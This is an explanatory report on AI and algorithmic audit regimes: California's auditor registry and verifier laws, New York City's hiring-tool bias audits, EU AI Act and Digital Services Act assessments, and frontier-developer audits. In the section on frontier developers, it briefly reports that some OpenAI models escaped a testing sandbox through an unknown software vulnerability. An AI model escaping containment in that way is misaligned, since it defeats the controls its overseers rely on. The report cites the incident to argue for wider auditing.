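They also calculated how different audits would perform, using assumptions rather than data from real audits. For example, they assumed that an in-house team reports 60% of the faults it finds and an outside firm 90%. Under these assumptions, an outside firm using the auditee's own model family caught and reported 9% of the faults in its weakest category, while an in-house team with different technology and better-protected records managed 52%. Mainly the broad point holds when the assumptions change, which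 is that an outside auditor with the same blind spots as the auditee adds little.

The lowest-grade rule also leaves out a lot of information. In the same calculations, the in-house audit had an overall grade of 1 but did better than an audit with a grade of 2. The scheme doesn't grade control of scope or publication either. HireVue and Pymetrics each hired and paid an outside auditor, so both audits would get 2 for control of the auditor, although only the Northeastern team had a guaranteed right to publish. Still, the scheme covers more than New York City's definition of an independent auditor, which Ghanem and Al-Bander say concerns only who controls the auditor.

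### Can the law require a profession that barely exists?

The Assembly committee's July 2026 analysis lists California's attempts to require independent AI audits. SB 53, on developers of the most advanced models, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, lost their audit clauses before becoming law. SB 503, on bias in health care AI, had also lost its audit clause and was still pending. An earlier version of AB 1064, on children's use of chatbots, required audits, and the governor vetoed the bill. Three other pending bills did require audits.

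The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors, in a letter that called the existing supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They argued that being a third party matters less than being a qualified professional who follows common standards and faces consequences for misconduct. Without such standards, companies and courts can't tell how much to rely on an auditor's report.

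The committee took this as a reason to build the missing framework. Waiting to require audits is also a problem, because few people will train for a profession that nobody has to hire. Britain required companies to have their accounts audited in 1844, 36 years before ICAEW received its royal charter. That precedent also partly supports the trade groups, because many early auditors were shareholders with no training in accounts.

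### California's registry: AB 1405

In September 2026 California enacted two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. Under AB 1405 (final text on CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. This is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law. A newspaper that sends made-up job applications to a hiring tool is probably exempt, because it is testing the tool's answers and not the company's controls.

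To register, an auditor lists its certificates and the California laws it covers, submits its standard procedure, and explains any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods. It doesn't have to pass an exam. The auditor must assign people with the right skills to each audit, but the agency doesn't have to check this beforehand. The agency must tell the public that registration is not an endorsement.

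The report must set out the scope, the results and the evidence for them, possible remedies, and whether the auditee followed its own safety rules. It must also state what the auditor could not assess, including important gaps in access, so an auditor who saw only documents would have to say so. The auditor must keep the supporting records for at least ten years, which would allow someone to re-check the work later. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the auditee, and doesn't require anyone to publish it.

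The conflict rules bar auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or having a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable fee from the auditee doesn't count as such an interest.

An earlier draft of the law barred an auditor from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing any organisation that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The final law drops the waiting period after the audit. An individual may not seek, discuss or accept a job with the auditee while working on the audit, but may start negotiating as soon as that work ends. The ban on recent employees now covers only those who had a significant role in whatever the audit examines. These changes make it easier for audit firms to recruit experts from industry, but auditors can still hope for a later job with the auditee.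 The agency may adopt further standards, which could restore a waiting period.

Licensed accountants must register, but they satisfy the rules on reports and conflicts of interest if they follow their own profession's standards. If the agency concludes that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. Accountants have a longer record of enforcing such rules than AI auditors, although the board may have little experience with machine learning.

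AB 1405 changes auditors' incentives much less than the Gujarat reforms did. The auditee still chooses and pays the auditor. The agency may investigate reports of misconduct, and audit firms may not punish employees who make them, but the law doesn't provide for random re-checks. Gujarat's old system had certificates and penalties too. Much will depend on whether the agency uses its power to write regulations to require checks of audits that nobody has complained about.

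### California's verifiers: SB 813

The companion law lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) based on their proven expertise in assessing AI risks. In the version the Assembly committee examined in July 2026, the planned seven-member commission would have written two levels of standards, one for meeting the legal minimum and one for going well beyond it. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI.

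The legislature dropped the commission and the two levels of standards from SB 813. The final text requires the Government Operations Agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for choosing IVOs. The agency must first consider existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. California will therefore have criteria for expert assessors before it has its own standards for safe systems.

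An IVO may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result, and the company may not control the IVO's conclusions. Each year the IVO must tell the agency and the legislature about its methods and any changes in funding that affect its independence. Developers and deployers don't have to use an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is relevant but doesn't settle the case.

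The trade group TechNet warned that developers could face conflicting rules as other states acted, citing a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. Virginia's HB 797 concerns a study of licensing.

### Standards for auditors elsewhere

The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. These systems are the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to control its AI. A software company could hold a certificate for its management system and still sell a hiring tool that fails the four-fifths rule, because the certificate covers how the company manages its AI. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the standard covers impartiality but not shared AI models or the risk that someone has altered the evidence.

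Professional certificates apply to individuals. ISACA, an association for information technology auditors, offers one in AI auditing. An exam can show that an auditor understands impact ratios, but not that the hospital handed over its complete log or that the auditor felt free to criticise a paying client. AB 1405 treats certificates as information for buyers, and auditors can register without one.

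The UK government has a roadmap for turning third-party AI assurance into a profession. It starts with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assurers need, and leaves formal certification for later. This avoids fixing requirements before people agree on what good work looks like, but a voluntary code can't stop an unqualified firm from selling audits. The government's risk-management toolkit for public bodies, published in September 2026, includes testing by people "independent from the AI project team". As Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, the toolkit doesn't define how independent they must be, so colleagues from another department could qualify.

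## What happened when New York City required bias audits?

New York City began requiring bias audits when few people had experience doing them. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible for the law, then wrote detailed rules and began enforcing them in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

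### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. The tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the agency's rules, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises, a tool does this only if the employer:

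- relies on its output alone,
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

If the invented hospital were in New York, the law would cover its scoring tool when the hospital automatically rejected everyone below the cut-off, but not when recruiters gave the score and the applicant's references equal weight.

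An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer hires the auditor. In *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), 17 auditors and other experts described how the law worked in practice. Some employers had done early audits in-house, arguing that a different department counted as independent.

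If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates a "scoring rate", the share of the group that scored above the sample's median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group to get the impact ratio. The rules require these figures for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, but the auditor may omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

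The scoring rate can hide a large disparity if the employer selects only a small share of applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 140 of them are men, the interview rate is 6% for women and 14% for men, so the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, along with the date it first used the tool. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request an alternative, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

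Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, based on a $1,500 fine every day. But the law doesn't specify whether each tool, job posting or applicant counts as a separate violation, so the real maximum could be higher.

### What the law leaves out

The audit doesn't have to cover age, disability, pregnancy or religion, and it has no pass mark. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.40 has complied with Local Law 144 and can keep using the tool without fixing it, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law places no duties on the companies that build the tools, even though they often hold the data the auditor needs. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that these companies resisted handing it over or cited confidentiality agreements.

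The law relies on publicity to make hiring fairer. In theory, applicants will avoid employers with biased tools, and employers will demand better tools. But an applicant who asks for a human reviewer cannot compare the reviewer with the tool, because no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for their recruiters.

### What an applicant can learn from a summary

These invented figures show part of a summary for a tool that selects applicants:

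| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 180 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Sex unknown | 100 | Not included | Not included | Not included |

A woman reading this would learn that the tool selected women slightly less often than men, but she might not notice how much that result depends on the 100 applicants in the last row. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 180 ÷ 500, or 36%, and the impact ratio would be 0.72. If the tool selected them all instead, the rate would be 280 ÷ 500, or 56%. Women would then have the highest rate, with an impact ratio of 1.00, and the ratio for men would be 50 ÷ 56, or 0.89.

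Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, made a similar calculation for real audits. They spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 from 31 organisations. In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Where the audits gave the number of such applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, in which every unknown applicant belonged to the same group, which is unlikely. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

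The airline JetBlue has published audits of hiring tools made by HireVue, which sells video interviews. An applicant could learn from the audits who made the tools, that DCI Consulting Group audited them, and how different groups fared. However, many figures in audits of HireVue tools matched across several employers. Gerchick and colleagues thought it likely that JetBlue, the drug company Pfizer, the retailer Burlington and the bank Citizens had published results from the same underlying analyses. An applicant to JetBlue therefore can't tell how many of the people in the figures had applied to JetBlue.

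Other summaries contain even less. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. In 86%, they could not identify the date of first use, which the rules require. According to Wright and colleagues, an audit of the construction company Lendlease gave no impact ratios for race.

### Pooled data and test data

The similar figures may have an innocent explanation, because the rules let an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. But pooling can hide one employer's results. In this invented example, a law firm contributes 200 applicants to a pool of 10,000:

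| Source of data | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Other employers | 2,450 of 4,900 | 2,352 of 4,900 | 0.96 |
| Pool | 2,500 of 5,000 | 2,372 of 5,000 | 0.95 |

The law firm can publish the 0.95. Pooling different jobs has the same effect.

If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data", meaning any data that don't come from actual use of the tool. About 16% of the reports Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data. In one, the auditor gave fictitious applicants scores from a random number generator. Random scores will be much the same for every group whatever the tool does, so the audit revealed nothing about it.

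Auditors also have wide discretion over real data. One told Groves and colleagues that the guidance barely covers sampling, so a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that "would give stellar results". The rules forbid guessing applicants' race or sex, but auditors said people still did. One client with no data on sex had assumed that half its applicants were men.

### The search for audits at 391 employers

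Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list of mostly companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, but only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The students could not have seen notices that employers send only after someone applies.

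These numbers suggest widespread violations but don't prove them. An employer decides for itself whether its tool "substantially assists" its decisions, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that judgement. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might give it too little weight for the law to apply. It might also have hidden an unfavourable audit, or never have heard of the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

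Of the 26 employers that replied to emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using its tools for New York jobs in order to comply. One had published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

The published results were also suspiciously good. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold low ratios, which could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more than the city's fines. One employer took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

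The results look worse in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, where 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, so a small share of low ones can be spread across many audits. The later collection also covers another year. In both studies, the researchers could only count what employers had chosen to publish.

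### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The office called the enforcement "ineffective".

The city agency relied mainly on complaints but received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. They work for DCI, which sells these audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

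The agency had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies published the results. The agency had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

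The gap between 1 and 17 is good evidence that the agency's reviews were superficial. It doesn't show that 17 companies broke the law, because the violations were only potential and one company could have had several. It also doesn't show how many employers failed to publish a required audit, since all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published one.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

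Sources disagree on whether the agency could have investigated violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gave it no power to do so. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows such investigations but that the agency rarely conducted them. The agency defended itself by citing a lack of resources, which suggests that it did not see a legal barrier.

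### Too narrow or barely enforced?

One explanation for the weak results is that the law covers too little. The public comments on the draft rules support this. Civil society groups wanted to delete the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves, while industry groups wanted to keep it, and it stayed. A person who worked with the law told Groves (*Code & conduct*, 2024) that heavy lobbying by large employment companies had narrowed its scope. The 23 employers that considered themselves exempt also fit this explanation, although nobody checked whether they were right.

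The other explanation is that employers had little reason to fear the agency. The main evidence is the Comptroller's audit and the clients who paid for audits of covered tools but did not publish the results. Any who kept using the tools broke the law as written, and catching them would not have required a change to the definition.

The Comptroller's evidence about how the agency behaved is stronger, but the law's narrow scope probably explains more of the missing audits. To prove that an employer needs an audit, an investigator has to use interviews and internal records to find out how much weight its recruiters give a score. An underfunded agency will rarely do that for thousands of employers. Stricter enforcement also wouldn't force anyone to repair a biased tool, and the rules would still permit weak audits, such as those based on pooled data that hide one employer's results.

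Auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law got some clients to document their systems and discuss them more widely. But nobody has shown that it reduced discrimination in hiring, and this would be hard to find out because there is no baseline or central collection of audits.

### New enforcement and new proposals

The agency has become more assertive since Zohran Mamdani became mayor in 2026. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) notes. By November he had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. Levine can issue subpoenas, which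 could help establish how employers actually use a score if he uses them to enforce this law.

It isn't clear whether the new approach has yet produced a case under Local Law 144. In 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law, and much of the agency's recent work concerns prices and subscriptions.

Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Legislators are also considering new ones. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The ten AI bills the Council considered in October don't appear to amend Local Law 144. One of them, Introduction 2602, would require third-party validation before anyone could market, sell or deploy an AI system. Tomkowitz (2026), testifying for the US Chamber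 of Commerce, objected that this would amount to requiring advance approval, even for low-risk software.

A bill in the New York State Senate would require employers with at least 100 employees to have an "impartial auditor" assess their hiring tools. It would cover every characteristic that the state's human rights law protects, including age and disability. Wright and colleagues propose closing the loophole more directly, by covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it. An investigator would then only have to show that the employer uses such a tool.

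## When does European Union law require an outside auditor?

The EU's AI Act requires an outside assessor only for some biometric systems and for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. It classes hiring tools as high-risk but lets their developers do the assessment, whereas New York made employers hire an outsider to audit them. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay for an independent audit every year.

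### A hiring tool that its developer assesses

If the company behind the invented nursing tool wants to sell it in the EU once the high-risk rules apply, it must first complete a conformity assessment, because Annex III of the AI Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. For hiring tools, the act prescribes "internal control", meaning the company's own staff carry out the assessment.

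The auditors check that the company's quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing and testing the tool, handling data and dealing with faults, meets the act's requirements. They then examine the technical documentation, which covers the tool's purpose, design, training data and test results. They decide whether this documentation shows that the tool meets the act's rules on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Finally, they confirm that the company built the tool, and plans to monitor it after sale, as the documents describe.

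The company signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark (which indicates that a product meets EU rules) and registers the tool in an EU database. It must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool. The law does not require an outsider to check any of this, so the hospital that buys the tool is relying on the developer's word.

According to the act, legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but not with risks such as discrimination. The European Commission can later extend this requirement to hiring tools without a new act of Parliament.

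### A biometric system that may need a notified body

Suppose another company sells software that recognizes the faces of banned supporters in a stadium crowd. It may use internal control only if it has applied official standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover the act's technical requirements. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. If the customer were the police or an immigration authority, a public authority would take the notified body's place.

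The notified body examines the same quality management system and technical documentation, but it has more power than most of the private auditors described so far. It can examine the training and test data, demand further tests and run its own. If other checks are not enough, it can get access to the trained model, including its parameters. Its certificate lasts up to four years, and it carries out periodic audits during that time.

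The standards that let the company avoid an outside audit are called harmonised standards. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and the EU publishes references to them in its Official Journal. A developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers. For example, if a standard specified how to measure face-matching errors in different age groups, a company that followed it would be presumed to meet the corresponding rule. An authority could still find a breach, but it would have to show why following the standard wasn't enough.

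The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. A quality management standard doesn't cover the technical requirements, so if the rules applied today, the stadium company would need a notified body. Once the other standards arrive, it will be able to assess itself, so the new standards could reduce the number of outside assessments.

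It therefore matters who writes the standards. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Dates and notified bodies

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment frameworks.

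The regulation also explains the exemption for older systems. A developer that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool before December 2027 can keep selling the same model to new customers without an assessment, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives developers a reason to launch before the deadline and then change as little as possible.

The regulation's transitional rules suggest that legislators expected a shortage of notified bodies ready to assess AI. Bodies that already certify products such as medical devices may assess the AI in those products if they meet certain conditions, and they have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. Biometric systems have no such arrangement, so a body that wants to assess the stadium software must seek designation for remote biometric identification. The regulation adds separate codes for the underlying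 technology, such as machine learning that processes images.

A developer normally chooses and pays its notified body, which creates the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat's environmental audits. The European Union has changed who chooses for systems that its AI Office supervises directly, which include many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, though the developer still pays.

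### Checks after a system is on sale

Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce product rules, can check any high-risk system after it goes on sale, whether or not an outside auditor assessed it first. They can demand the documentation and datasets, and the source code if documents and tests don't show whether the system complies. They can order a developer to fix or withdraw a system. For a large company, fines for breaching the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

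The AI Office has similar powers over the systems it supervises. Under the 2026 amendments, it can enter a company's premises, copy its records and appoint independent auditors. An equality body that suspects discrimination can also obtain documents, but it must now request them from the market surveillance authority.

These powers could make self-assessment more honest, because a developer knows that a regulator may read its file. The effect will depend on how often regulators look. New York's experience is a warning, since the city's agency also had legal powers but reviewed employers' audits only superficially.

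### The yearly audit of large platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires an outside auditor for the same very large platforms and search engines that must share data with researchers. The auditor checks whether they comply with the act's duties, which include handling reports of illegal content, labelling advertisements, protecting children, explaining how algorithms choose what users see, and assessing and reducing systemic risks such as harm to elections.

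The platform chooses the auditor, subject to three main independence rules. For 12 months before and after the audit, the auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the matters it audits. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. The Commission's regulation on audit methods sets out how the platform must verify its auditor's skills and independence, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*.

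In the social network X's *Independent Audit* (2024), the consultancy FTI Consulting declared that the staff it assigned had not worked on any matter for X in the previous 12 months, but the act's rule applies to the whole firm. FTI also declined to attach proof of its team's expertise to the report, offering to share it confidentially on request.

Auditors must reach their conclusions with reasonable assurance, which in accountancy means a high but not absolute level of confidence. FTI found no definition specific to this kind of audit and settled on "a level of comfort short of a guarantee". For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion must explain why in the report.

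A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Google's auditor found that the company complied with 94% of the audited obligations but still had to give each service a negative opinion. Google (2025) objected to the rule, arguing that a negative conclusion might concern only paperwork or an isolated event. The objection is reasonable, because a platform that fails one duty gets the same overall result as one that fails thirty. The individual conclusions are therefore a better guide to compliance than the overall opinion.

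After an audit that isn't fully positive, the platform has one month to write an implementation report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or justifying why it won't and describing what it will do instead. This requirement may achieve little. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that the auditor FTI had judged Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years running. The site again refused to verify the age of all visitors, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. FTI rejected that reasoning, but only a regulator or a court can force the site to change.

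### What the auditors found

The accountancy firm KPMG, which audits some of these platforms itself, compared the first two rounds in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Its percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments overall | 1 | 1 |
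| Positive overall | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Negative conclusions on individual duties | 11% | 6% |

KPMG elsewhere counts 18 negative reports in 2024. The difference probably comes from the two services with no overall opinion, since Gjorgjiev (2026) notes that every report that year except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. Temu and XNXX had not published their 2025 audits by December 2025.

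In 2025 platforms most often failed the duty to tell people promptly what they had decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. Auditors reached a negative conclusion on this for 43% of the platforms they checked. They reached no negative conclusions on the rules for recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees, compared with 13% to 25% the year before. But those rules mainly require a platform to explain its algorithm and offer a version that doesn't profile users, so a platform can pass even if its algorithm steers teenagers towards harmful videos. The duties on systemic risk and minors cover that problem.

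Auditors most often reached no conclusion on those duties. KPMG's figures imply that auditors failed 2 of 23 services on the duty to reduce systemic risks and reached no conclusion on 4. On the safety of minors, they failed 2 of 21 and reached no conclusion on 3. The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% looks better than it should, because those percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion.

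Auditors left most of the gaps because the Commission was already investigating. According to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, an industry group of large audit firms advised its members to withhold conclusions in many such cases. The firms say the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok got no conclusion on systemic risk because of ongoing investigations. Zalando's gaps in 2025 were due to insufficient evidence.

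The conclusions auditors did reach on systemic risk were mostly about procedure. They checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. Several recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say whether a particular feature should have had one. Auditors also disagree about what the law means. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares eight platforms on the duty to let users declare paid promotions. All eight passed, although their auditors interpreted the duty differently and some tested it more rigorously than others.

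### X's auditors and the Commission

X's auditors can be compared directly with a regulator, because the European Commission finished investigating some of the duties the auditors were supposed to check.

FTI audited X from March to August 2024. It ignored the industry group's advice and was the only auditor in that round to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation and advertising affected those risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but never provided it. FTI could not get enough evidence to answer some other questions, such as whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and fairly.

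X declined to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's unfinished investigation and the unclear law. It hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO belongs to the industry group and withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. According to KPMG, BDO gave no negative conclusion on any individual obligation, and its overall opinion was negative only because of the number of open investigations. In its report, published by X (2025), BDO also states that X was responsible for deciding which obligations applied to it.

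The report appeared in late November 2025. On 5 December the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching three duties:

- **Deceptive design.** Anyone could pay for the blue checkmark, which suggested that X had verified the account. Slaughter and May, a law firm, notes that the act doesn't require platforms to verify users but does forbid them to pretend that they have.
- **Advertising archive.** X must keep a public, searchable record of its advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) found that the search tool was neither properly searchable nor reliable.
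- **Researchers' access.** X put unlawful obstacles in the way of researchers who wanted public data.

BDO had reached no conclusion on duties under investigation, including these three, so its audit gave the public no warning of the breaches that the regulator announced days later. An audit that reaches no conclusion wherever there is serious suspicion is of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust the platform.

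The comparison with FTI is less complete. X cited the conclusions of its independent audit when it defended the advertising archive, and the European Commission rejected the argument. The auditor was presumably more lenient than the Commission on this point, since X would hardly have cited an audit that agreed with the Commission. FTI was harsh on systemic risk, but the Commission had not yet reached a decision on that issue when it fined X, so its ruling can't show whether FTI was right. The case also shows a large gap in the independence rules. X broke none of them when it replaced a critical auditor with one whose industry group had announced in advance that its members would often stay silent.

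The European Union's regulation on audit methods describes a platform's audit as one source of information among several, and one that can "meaningfully inform regulatory supervision". The auditor isn't meant to replace the regulator, but an auditor that waits for the regulator to finish an investigation before giving a conclusion can't inform that supervision. The Commission could largely solve this problem by stating that an open investigation does not justify withholding a conclusion.

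### Should developers assess themselves?

The case for self-assessment rests partly on cost. The European Union's amending regulation says that compliance with the AI Act has proved more burdensome than expected and that most companies in the EU are small. But much of that burden comes from missing standards and guidance, which developers need no matter who does the assessment. The most important figure would be how much an outside assessment would add to a small developer's costs, and the regulation gives no estimate of it.

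The evidence that auditors are scarce is better. Albert found that three firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 platform audits, for some of the richest companies in the world. The AI Act would cover far more hiring tools than there are large platforms. If every tool needed an outside assessor in December 2027, developers would probably face long queues or rushed assessments.

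Developers also know their systems better than outside auditors do. FTI spent five months on X and still couldn't answer some of its own questions. But developers' knowledge helps the public only if they look for problems and report them. DUO's own check of its student grant profile missed disparities that outsiders later measured.

The platform audits add evidence against self-assessment. The act requires every large platform to have an internal compliance department, yet auditors chosen by the platforms themselves found breaches at almost all of them. Some breaches were minor, but others, such as failing to tell people how to challenge a decision, matter to the people affected and are easy for a company to put off fixing. Hiring-tool developers are unlikely to be more careful, judging by what the UK's data protection regulator found when it audited some of them.

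On this evidence, a hiring tool should have an outside check, but X's case shows that an outside auditor is not enough if the audited company can choose a less critical one the next year. As a workable compromise, regulators could assign outside assessors to a random sample of self-assessed tools. This would require far fewer auditors than assessing every tool, and any developer could still be checked. The AI Office can already do something similar for the systems it supervises, because it has the power to appoint its own auditors.

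ChatGPT will be an early test of how the Digital Services Act and the AI Act work together. The Commission has listed it as a very large search engine, and its first independent audit should come in 2027. The 2026 amendments make the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems of this kind, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. The auditor will therefore have to judge whether OpenAI has adequately assessed a chatbot's risks under rules that legislators wrote mainly for social networks and search engines.

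## How are the developers of the most capable models audited?

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People use these models for so many purposes that no single selection rate or error rate could summarize their effects. Auditors therefore tend to examine the company's safety commitments, security and internal controls, and sometimes the dangerous things its models can do.

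These models can also cause harm before anyone outside the company uses them. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off testing environment, by using a previously unknown software vulnerability. An auditor who examined only the products on sale would have had no reason to look at the sandbox. To cover such risks, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends auditing the whole company, including the models that only its own staff use.

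### Compliance and adequacy

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that scores above 60% on the company's own test of whether the model can help a beginner make a dangerous virus. It also promises that no more than 40 employees will be able to copy the model's weights.

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company did what it promised. The auditor confirms that staff ran the virus test on the version they released, that this version scored 52%, and that nobody changed the threshold after seeing the result, so the company kept its promise about the test. The auditor also finds that 65 accounts can copy the weights, which breaks the company's promise about them.

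To judge adequacy, an auditor asks whether the promises were good enough. A model that scores 52% might still help someone with a biology degree, or the test might leave out the hardest step. Forty people may be too many if a foreign government is trying to recruit one of them. The auditor needs specialists in biology and security to answer such questions, and somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

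A compliance audit on its own can reward vague promises. The developer would have passed if it had promised only to "limit access to the weights appropriately". An adequacy assessment would catch the vagueness, but its conclusions depend more on judgement, so a company can dispute them more easily.

### The Illinois act

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

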